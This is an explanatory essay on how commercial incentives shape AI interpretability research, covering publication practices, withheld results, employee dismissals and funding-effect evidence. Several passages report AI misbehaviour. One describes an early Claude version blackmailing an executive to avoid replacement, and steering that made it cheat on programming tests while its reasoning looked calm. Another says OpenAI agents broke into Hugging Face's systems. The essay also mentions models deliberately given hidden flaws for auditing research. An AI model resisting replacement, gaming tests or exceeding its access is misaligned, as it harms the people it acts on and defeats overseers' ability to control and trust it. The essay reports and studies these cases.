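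"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identifies three approaches that have few or no papers and that companies are unlikely to gain much more incentive to pursue. These are the safety of many AI systems interacting, the design of systems that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a dangerous flaw so that researchers can study it. Mechanistic interpretability is not among the three.

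The count is now out of date, and one of the three gaps, research on model organisms, soon looked smaller. Amodei's 2025 essay describes an experiment in which one Anthropic team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The experiment was research on a model organism, but it also gave Anthropic a way to test its interpretability methods. A topic with little commercial appeal of its own can become attractive when it helps with another topic.

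Even an up-to-date count of published papers could not show that commercial pressure caused the pattern. A company may publish a lot on a topic because its customers want it, because its founders care about it, or because only its staff have access to the relevant model. A count also doesn't measure effort, since ten short papers may take less work than one large project, and it leaves out research that a company chose not to publish.

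Following the same researchers over time, as historians did with Morganroth, would give better evidence. If researchers kept their topics when they joined a company but produced twice as much, that would point to industrial selection. If they changed topics soon after joining, that would suggest direct pressure, particularly if similar researchers who stayed at universities did not.

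## What do companies publish, and what do they hold back?

Interpretability researchers at companies publish some papers that anonymous reviewers have examined and others that go straight onto their employer's website. A count of published papers gives both kinds the same weight. How much readers can check also varies from case to case.

### Where company researchers publish

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes most of its major papers on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team started the site in December 2021, a few months after Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal known for interactive articles, went on hiatus. Olah had helped found Distill and had published earlier work there. The team writes on the front page of the *Thread* that it would previously have submitted its articles to Distill, but instead it followed the example of a researcher who simply built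 websites for his projects.

No outside editor decides what appears on the Thread. Authors get comments on drafts from colleagues and from some outside researchers they invite. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) thank nine named readers and other members of Goodfire's interpretability team for detailed comments. The nine include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard and Tom McGrath of Goodfire.

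Specialists like these may catch mistakes that an assigned reviewer would miss. But the authors choose them and can ignore their advice, and in this case readers can't see what the specialists wrote. Some also have indirect financial ties to Anthropic, because Anthropic owns a small part of Goodfire and Google DeepMind's parent company owns a large stake in Anthropic.

The team has sometimes published the comments as well. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper on how models pack many concepts into a few neurons, includes signed comments from researchers at other organisations, some of whom had replicated parts of the work. Peer-reviewed papers rarely include another group's results alongside the original ones.

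Anthropic also publishes rough work in the Thread. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and says it will probably never write papers about some of them.

Companies write blog posts for a wider audience. They also post many of their papers, including the one on emotion concepts, on arXiv, a free archive whose moderators check that a submission is relevant scholarship but do not review its results. Some company researchers submit work to peer-reviewed conferences and journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems written for a peer-reviewed journal, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profits and universities.

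| Channel | Who can stop publication | Outside review beforehand | What readers usually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company blog | The company | None required | A summary, selected figures, sometimes a link to a paper |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Anthropic | Readers whom the authors invite | A long paper with interactive figures and appendices |
| arXiv | The company, or moderators on basic grounds | None | A full paper, sometimes code |
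| Conference or journal | The company, editors and reviewers | Reviewers whom the authors do not choose | A full paper, often code, sometimes the reviews |

Whether outsiders can check a paper often depends less on where it is published than on which model it studies. A conference reviewer has no more access to Claude's activations than any other outsider, so readers would have to take even a peer-reviewed paper about them largely on trust.

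### The case for and against self-publication

Self-publication is faster than submitting to a large conference, which takes about four months to decide on a paper. This speed matters because models go out of date quickly. Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by the time they published in April 2026, they could only describe it as a frontier model "at the time of our investigation."

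The format also allows more detail. Conferences typically limit the main text to about nine pages and do not require reviewers to read the appendices. The emotion paper has dozens of figures and includes its list of 171 emotions, its 100 story topics and the prompt used to generate the stories. A reader who wants to repeat the method on another model needs these details.

Conference review is not very reliable either. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent nearly 900 submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the other committee would have rejected about half the papers that one accepted. Interpretability reviewers also lack an agreed standard for judging experiments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the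 same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods were too inconsistent to compare.

Even an unreliable reviewer can recommend rejecting a paper unless the authors add a comparison with a simpler method or withdraw an exaggerated claim, whereas an invited reader can only suggest such changes. Many conferences also hide the authors' names from reviewers, which reduces the influence of a famous employer. The emotion paper names Anthropic as its authors' affiliation at the top, and people read and cite papers on the Thread whether or not anyone independent has approved them. An unknown academic who published the same way would probably get little attention.

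A team can publish work on its own site at once and still submit it to a journal afterwards, as physicists have done with preprints for decades. For the papers that other people rely on most, the extra months of review would then delay only the journal's approval.

### Has research merged with promotion?

Anthropic published its emotion research in two forms on the same day, as a long paper on the Thread and as a shorter post on its main website, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller noticed a "Try Claude" button at the top of the post and took it as a sign that companies no longer even pretend to separate inquiry from promotion.

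The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern for that emotion. They used these patterns as probes and for steering.

In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering the model with the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and steering it with "calm" lowered the rate.

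The button is poor evidence of a merger, because Anthropic uses it across its website. It appeared above a policy announcement in June 2025, on Anthropic's research index in November 2025 and on a general company page in February 2026. It shows that Anthropic hosts research summaries on a site that also sells Claude. Moller's essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a new publication, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

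Comparing the post with the paper is a better test. The post reports that a version of Claude blackmailed people, and that steering the model toward "desperate" could make it cheat on programming tests while its written reasoning stayed calm. A marketing department would probably not have chosen to advertise either finding. The post also cautions that the findings do not show that Claude feels anything, and notes that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

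Other qualifications appear only in the paper, which warns that the emotion patterns probably still reflect some accidental properties of the stories and discusses the study's limitations in a separate section. The post says that the patterns "strongly predicted" which tasks the model preferred. In the paper, the correlation for "blissful" is 0.71, so this pattern accounts for about half of the variation in preference. "Strongly" is fair, but readers of the post cannot tell how large the correlation is.

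Moller's more serious argument, which does not depend on the button, is that bias enters through emphasis and tone rather than fabrication. Moller accepts that the research may be scientifically meaningful. On this view, each result also implies that Anthropic understands its models well enough to control them. The post offers some support for this, since it suggests using the patterns to monitor models and calls the findings a "hopeful development". But a university team that found a promising way to monitor models would say so too. The emotion post is research presented favourably, and it would be hard to call it an advertisement.

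### Reasons for withholding research

The usual commercial reason for withholding work is to protect trade secrets. A full account of a model's internals could help a competitor copy its design. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements at a layer "about two-thirds of the way through the model", so readers know roughly where to look but not how many layers Claude has. Companies keep a model's parameters private for a similar commercial reason, although this also stops people from removing the model's safeguards.

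Company lawyers worry that a paper might reveal what data trained a model, print a user's private conversation or give away a patentable idea. At a listed company, an exaggerated claim about a product could also lead to a shareholder lawsuit, so legal review may sometimes make papers more accurate.

A different kind of reason to withhold research is the fear that it will speed up AI progress. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered whether interpretability findings might help people build more powerful models faster than they help make models safe. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalls that the essay with Hobbhahn grew partly out of concern about H3, a new model design whose inventors had drawn on interpretability research into how language models repeat earlier patterns in a text.

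Hobbhahn and Chan found very few cases in which studying a particular network had led to a more capable one. This did not reassure them much, because the methods might have been too weak to help anyone, and better ones would probably improve both safety and capability. They advised publishing most work widely and showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first. They also warned that a few decisions would account for most of the benefit or harm, so a record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

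The researchers they consulted disagreed about publication. Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that choosing good projects mattered more than rules on publication. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members would share findings only with each other and promise not to use them to build more capable models. Stephen Casper thought it was often better to avoid work too risky to publish. He argued that if anyone did such work, it should be people who would not profit from it. That condition would exclude company researchers who own shares in their employer.

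Later evidence has not settled the question. According to a comment from about March 2024 in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, no real capability gain from interpretability seemed to have lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, counts more kinds of analysis as interpretability and reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes many fundamental improvements to the study of attention, the mechanism models use to connect different parts of a text.

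Caution and self-interest often lead to the same decision. If a finding would help other companies build better models, a researcher worried about AI progress and a sales director may both want to keep it secret. Whether the company uses the finding itself can help distinguish these motives. If it keeps the finding out of its own models too, it gives up the commercial benefit and is probably acting from caution. If it uses the finding in its next product, it has protected its advantage and done little to slow AI progress. The company could still reply that it trusts itself more than its rivals, and it may be sincere, but that position also suits its commercial interests.

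A finding that a company's model performs worse than a rival's usually doesn't help anyone build a more powerful system, so caution is rarely a good reason to withhold it.

### Publication rules at the frontier developers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of the new rules, under which "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design Google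 published in 2017 that underlies nearly all of today's language models.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the company held back results showing weaker performance by its own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Self-interest easily explains the first decision but not the second, since a company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have published the work on OpenAI's models.

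According to Berkowitz's summary in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that its process helps researchers avoid wasted effort by telling them early what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both points can be true without answering the complaint, because the number of published papers does not show which ones are missing.

The newspaper's account covers DeepMind's research in general, and the interpretability team is a partial exception. In March 2025, about a week before the story appeared, the team published negative results on SAEs, a method it had put a lot of effort into. But these results reflected badly on the method and did no obvious damage to Gemini. Google was slower to publish a document about Gemini itself. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes the lawmakers' complaint that Google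 released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before a six-page safety report. A spokesperson defended the company's conduct.

Anthropic's interpretability team, by contrast, says it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It says it weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases. It does not disclose its detailed criteria because it believes that would be irresponsible. That may be right, but without the criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers ever count commercial harm as a risk.

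OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, but that sharing safety research would become more important. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and most details of its design, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI still publishes safety work, including research on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

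Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as "an informal promotional entity" for the company, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). The article also quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who said the company remained committed to long-term research and that deploying products made its science more rigorous. Cunningham did not work on interpretability, so his experience is only indirect evidence about the field.

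### How unreported attempts weaken a published result

Withholding failed experiments can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed inputs, not estimates for any company.

Suppose that 30% of new interpretability methods really work. A test gives a positive result for 80% of the methods that work (its power) and for 10% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). A team tests one method once, gets a positive result and publishes it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method works is

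(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%.

Now suppose that the team runs three independent tests, on three different models for example, and publishes one positive result without mentioning the others. A method that works has a 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% chance of at least one positive result. A method that doesn't work has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance. The reader sees the same paper as before, but the chance that the method works is now

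(0.3 × 0.992) / (0.3 × 0.992 + 0.7 × 0.271) ≈ 61%.

A reader who doesn't know about the other tests will still put the chance that the method works at 77%. If the team reported all three results, that estimate would be 14% if only one was positive, 86% if two were, and more than 99% if all three were. The unreported results could therefore be very unfavorable or very favorable to the method, although the team has little reason to withhold favorable ones.

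The drop from 77% to 61% is correct only if the tests are independent. If all three share a flaw, such as the same badly chosen examples, the second and third add less information and hiding them matters less. A team that tries twenty versions of a method and publishes only the best would mislead readers more than the team in this example.

The calculation is the same whoever pays the researchers. Academics also leave failed experiments unpublished, because journals and hiring committees prefer successes. Companies have an additional commercial reason to do so, and when the model is private, nobody outside the company can repeat the missing tests. Informal outlets such as *Circuits Updates* reduce the problem because small or disappointing results take less work to report there, but only if the team uses them for failures.

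### Agreements not to criticise an employer

Outsiders can learn about a company's research from former employees as well as from papers. Former employees can describe results that were never published, unless a contract forbids it.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused were told in the paperwork that they could lose their vested equity. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed these terms in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said that the equity at risk made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have existed. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees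 from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

Anthropic's severance terms were narrower. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and that some had not made clear whether people could disclose them. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, the company promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

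These changes let former employees criticise their employer, but not reveal confidential information. For example, a researcher may say that a company neglects safety and still be unable to publish the experiment that convinced them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. They worked on alignment and safety more broadly than interpretability, but the dispute is about how much researchers may tell outside experts about a private model, a question interpretability researchers also face.

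That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, access to internal records so it could investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

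Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

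OpenAI rejects this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reprints a 9 October statement from the company's research leaders. They say a thorough investigation found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information, as well as a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They also say OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company did not specify the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

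The public evidence does not show which side is right. An employer can have good legal reasons for silence, and dismissed employees may not know, or may leave out, the most damaging facts. But OpenAI could have told the three privately what they had done, and by Korbak's account it did not tell him. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to them in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points to an earlier case. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the company used the leak as a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. The two disputed cases are consistent with a pattern of retaliation or with strict enforcement of confidentiality rules.

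Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other OpenAI employees from speaking to outsiders. The remaining researchers know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but OpenAI's public explanation does not make clear what they may share. One of the letter's recommendations was therefore that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

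On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, although Korbak and Balesni had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. At least one of the agreements lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information. All three dismissed researchers objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

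## What is known about the effect of industry funding on research results?

Researchers say there is a funding effect when company-funded studies favour the funder more often than other studies do. This statistical association does not by itself show that money caused the difference or that any particular study is wrong. The best evidence comes from medicine, where many studies are similar enough to compare.

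### The evidence from medicine

The standard review of the subject is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017 for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

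The review's findings are risk ratios. The risk ratio for favourable results is the share of industry-sponsored studies with favourable results, divided by the same share for other studies. A ratio of 1 would mean the two shares are equal.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
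| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 implies that if half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, about 64% of the company's studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to use.

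Poor methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between industry-funded and other studies in the usual signs of a weak trial, such as faulty randomisation, patients lost to follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes. Industry studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks miss.

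Part of the gap can arise without bias, because a company that drops weak drugs early and pays for large trials only of promising ones will get more favourable results. But this does not explain why conclusions matched results less often in industry studies than in others.

The effect also varies across medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a 2014 plan for a review of surgical trials, counts 11 earlier studies of the question in surgery. Five found an association between sponsorship and positive outcomes, and six did not. Most of the 11 used arbitrary samples of trials, so the disagreement may be due more to the studies' methods than to surgery itself.

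### How bias gets into a well-run study

The Cochrane reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from how researchers frame the question to how they describe the results, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Most of these leave randomisation and blinding intact.

The influence of industry funding is easiest to see in the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of the same drug. Even when such a trial is accurate, doctors may still not know whether a competitor's cheaper drug works as well.

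Researchers also choose which outcome to treat as the main one. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking positive by luck. The chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Readers can detect a change of main outcome only by comparing the published report with the original plan. Researchers who compared reports with plans for industry trials, including trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, found discrepancies.

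Leaving disappointing trials unpublished can skew the whole literature, even if every published trial is sound. The wording of a paper's conclusion can also mislead. If a trial finds a small benefit on one measure and none on the others, the paper might still conclude that the drug is "effective and well tolerated", and many busy readers see only that sentence.

### Technology companies control the data as well as the money

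In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology research is more vulnerable to industry influence than most fields because the industry under study holds the data, runs the key experiments and provides much of the funding. University researchers can test a drug by giving it to patients, for example, but they need Facebook's cooperation to experiment on its ranking algorithm.

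In one of their examples, whether a result counted as significant depended on the threshold the researchers chose. Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook benefits its users' well-being and accepted a result as significant if p was below 0.1, where p is the chance of a result at least that large if there were no real effect. In a later collaboration, Meta and academic researchers studied possible harms to democracy and applied a stricter test. People who stopped using the platform before the 2020 US election voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with p = 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, p rose to 0.076, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

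The stricter test was reasonable, because correcting for many outcomes is good practice. But the example shows that whether a number counts as a finding can depend on the choice of test, which most readers never notice.

During the same election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content while the study was running, and it did not tell the journal's reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. They cite cases that support their argument but do not estimate how common such cases are. They also reject a complete separation of universities from industry, because collaboration gives academics data they could not get otherwise.

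### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Members of the same group then tried to measure how widespread industry ties are. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted funding, employment or collaboration as a link if it fell within the journals' disclosure period of three to five years.

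They found such a link for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed one to readers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a link. These figures are probably too low, because public records captured only 14% of the years in which, according to editors' CVs, a company had funded an editor.

About a third of the academic editors also had links, as did 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals printed. From this the researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a link. That estimate is less certain than the 49% figure because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have links as often as the few who agreed to be named.

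The study did not test whether linked papers reached conclusions that suited the companies, so the links it found do not show that results were biased. It also counted weak links, such as having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee, which gives a researcher little reason to be lenient toward Facebook.

It did find that industry links were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave. Food companies' grants show a similar pattern. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes one sample in which 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food. As in the heart drug case, the companies in both fields may have changed researchers' interests or funded people whose interests already suited the companies.

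### What citation counts show about AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences through 2022 and identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
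|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The typical industry-funded paper therefore received about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but this comparison is misleading, and the medians are a better guide. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so the number of citations a paper needs to count as highly cited is different for each group. The ratio also tends to fall as a group gets larger.

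Some of the other effects are small. Funding type had a correlation of 0.133 with citations, which Gnewuch and colleagues interpreted as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The usual measure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. Industry-funded papers cite work that is on average less than four months newer than the work other papers cite. They also disproportionately cite one another, by about two percentage points, but the other two groups do this even more with their own papers.

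The citation counts suggest that a mistake in an industry-funded paper would reach more readers, but they are not evidence that industry-funded findings are false. People cite papers for being right, for being wrong, for having well-known authors or for introducing a widely used tool. Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular programming library for machine learning, has a huge number of citations for the last reason.

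### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate with health researchers. They set up a council that had spent more than $130 million on research by 1986. Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing projects, who were often lawyers, funded research on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer but refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

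Abdalla and Abdalla examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of the 33 with known funding, or 58%, had ever received a grant or award from a large technology company. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. When the researchers also counted past jobs and student fellowships, the figure rose to 32 of 33, again with 16 unknown.

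Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their analogy between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is harder to prove than a death from lung cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla also do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research. Court documents revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, but nothing comparable exists for technology companies. The pair chose the comparison partly so that readers' disgust at tobacco funding would make them look harder at technology funding.

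The New Statesman, a British magazine, reported in 2021 that some researchers welcomed the analogy, while academics at another conference had rejected the paper as conspiracy thinking. The critics have a point, because a comparison chosen to provoke disgust can lead readers to assume bad intentions that nobody has shown. But Google itself has used the milder version of the argument, questioning critical research by a campaign group on the ground that Oracle, a competitor, had funded the group.

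The analogy with tobacco is even weaker for interpretability. Tobacco companies gained from hiding dangers that they could not remove from cigarettes. An AI developer that finds a fault inside its model can often fix it and sell a better product. The analogy is stronger when a fault is expensive to fix or would delay a release.

### What AI safety and ethics researchers think

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why the field does so few studies with human participants. In the interviews, a policy manager at a non-profit objected that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust, and that people defer to it because "the AI labs have the best scientists". Two academics also doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research.

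Some interviewees, including the only one from industry, worried about the influence of commercial incentives on the field. Interviewees also valued what companies can offer, especially data on how large numbers of people use AI. One technical researcher suspected that AI safety researchers are prejudiced against universities, assuming that good work rarely comes from them.

These opinions come from a small group recruited mainly through one conference, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry researchers were underrepresented. Some of the experts distrust company evidence, but the interviews do not show whether that distrust is justified.

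### Does the medical evidence apply to interpretability?

The effect of funding is unusually easy to study in drug trials because each trial has a product, something to compare it with and an outcome that the researchers chose in advance. Most trial reports also name the funder. Much interpretability research has no product, comparison or outcome chosen in advance. A team may examine a model's internals, look for interesting patterns and report what it finds.

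It can be hard to say which results favour the funder. Anthropic's blackmail experiment exposed a fault in the company's product but also helped its reputation for safety, so reasonable people could classify the paper either way. Goodfire's case is simpler because it sells interpretability, and almost any result showing that interpretability is useful favours the company.

Interpretability research may resemble laboratory biology more than drug trials. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (2013) notes that less is known about the effects of industry funding in basic science than in clinical research, but calls the available information "not reassuring".

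All the ways bias enters drug trials have equivalents in interpretability research. A team can compare its SAE with a badly tuned probe, report only the task on which it did best, leave out the models on which it failed, or label a pattern "deception" when it also responds to fiction and sarcasm. Interpretability researchers have more freedom to do this than drug researchers, who must usually register a trial in advance and satisfy a regulator before the drug goes on sale.

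Other differences should reduce the effect. Outsiders can rerun an experiment on an open-weight model cheaply. A developer that puts its own probes into a product, as Google has done with Gemini, also suffers if they don't work. And a Google DeepMind team published negative results on SAEs even though it had invested heavily in them.

It is therefore reasonable to suspect a funding effect in papers that compare a company's preferred method with an alternative, but the figure of 1.27 from medicine does not indicate its size. None of the studies above measured a funding effect in interpretability, and perhaps nobody has.

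### How to measure a funding effect in interpretability

A useful study would start with the part of the field that most resembles a drug trial. It could work as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with a clear comparison, such as whether SAEs detect harmful requests better than simple probes do. They decide in advance what counts as a favourable answer for each kind of funder.
2. They collect every public test of that question, including blog posts and papers on company websites, and record who employed and funded each author.
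3. They remove the names of authors, companies and models. One pair of raters records which method won and by how much. Another pair reads only the results and writes the conclusion it would draw.
4. They calculate the risk ratio for favourable results, as in the Cochrane review, and check whether company authors' conclusions go further beyond the raters' than other authors' do.

Comparing a paper's conclusions with its results would also work for exploratory papers and papers on private models, since raters need only the text. It would miss any bias in the results themselves.

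A clear gap between company and university results would have two possible explanations. Companies might exaggerate, or their methods might be better because they have more computing power and better engineers. Independent reruns on open-weight models could show which explanation is right. Suppose company papers report that a new method beats the old one by 10 percentage points, and university papers report 6. If reruns find a 5-point advantage for both groups, the company papers exaggerated more. If they find 9 points for companies and 5 for universities, the companies' versions were better.

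The main practical difficulty is that the field is small. If 50% of independent papers are favourable and the true risk ratio is the same as in medicine, the study would need about 210 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 in each group, it would miss the effect about three times in four. If Eric Ho is right that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, there may not yet be enough comparable papers, and a study that found no difference would be weak evidence that funding has no effect.

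Experiments that a team never published would not appear in the sample. To count them, the researchers would need a register of planned experiments, like those for clinical trials, or access to the companies' internal records.

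## How have companies' interpretability claims held up under outside checks?

Nobody has counted how often companies' interpretability claims fail, but outsiders have tested two prominent ones enough that we can trace them from announcement to correction. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic presented sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a way to untangle the concepts mixed together inside a language model. In 2026 a Goodfire researcher argued that very little mixing had been there in the first place.

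### Why researchers thought models were tangled

A neuron is a single unit in one of a model's layers, and it produces one number for each piece of input. The simplest way to interpret a model would be to work out what each neuron detects. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a neuron that seemed to rule out this approach because it responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The neuron was in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic.

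The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model has to represent three concepts. Each concept can be a direction in the plane of the two neurons' activity, with the directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading for each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5, and the model can ignore negative readings. It risks confusion only when two concepts appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, a given pair appears together in one text in 10,000. The arrangement therefore causes little confusion, but each neuron responds to more than one concept.

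If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them, and SAEs were supposed to do that.

### Anthropic's claims and the limits it stated

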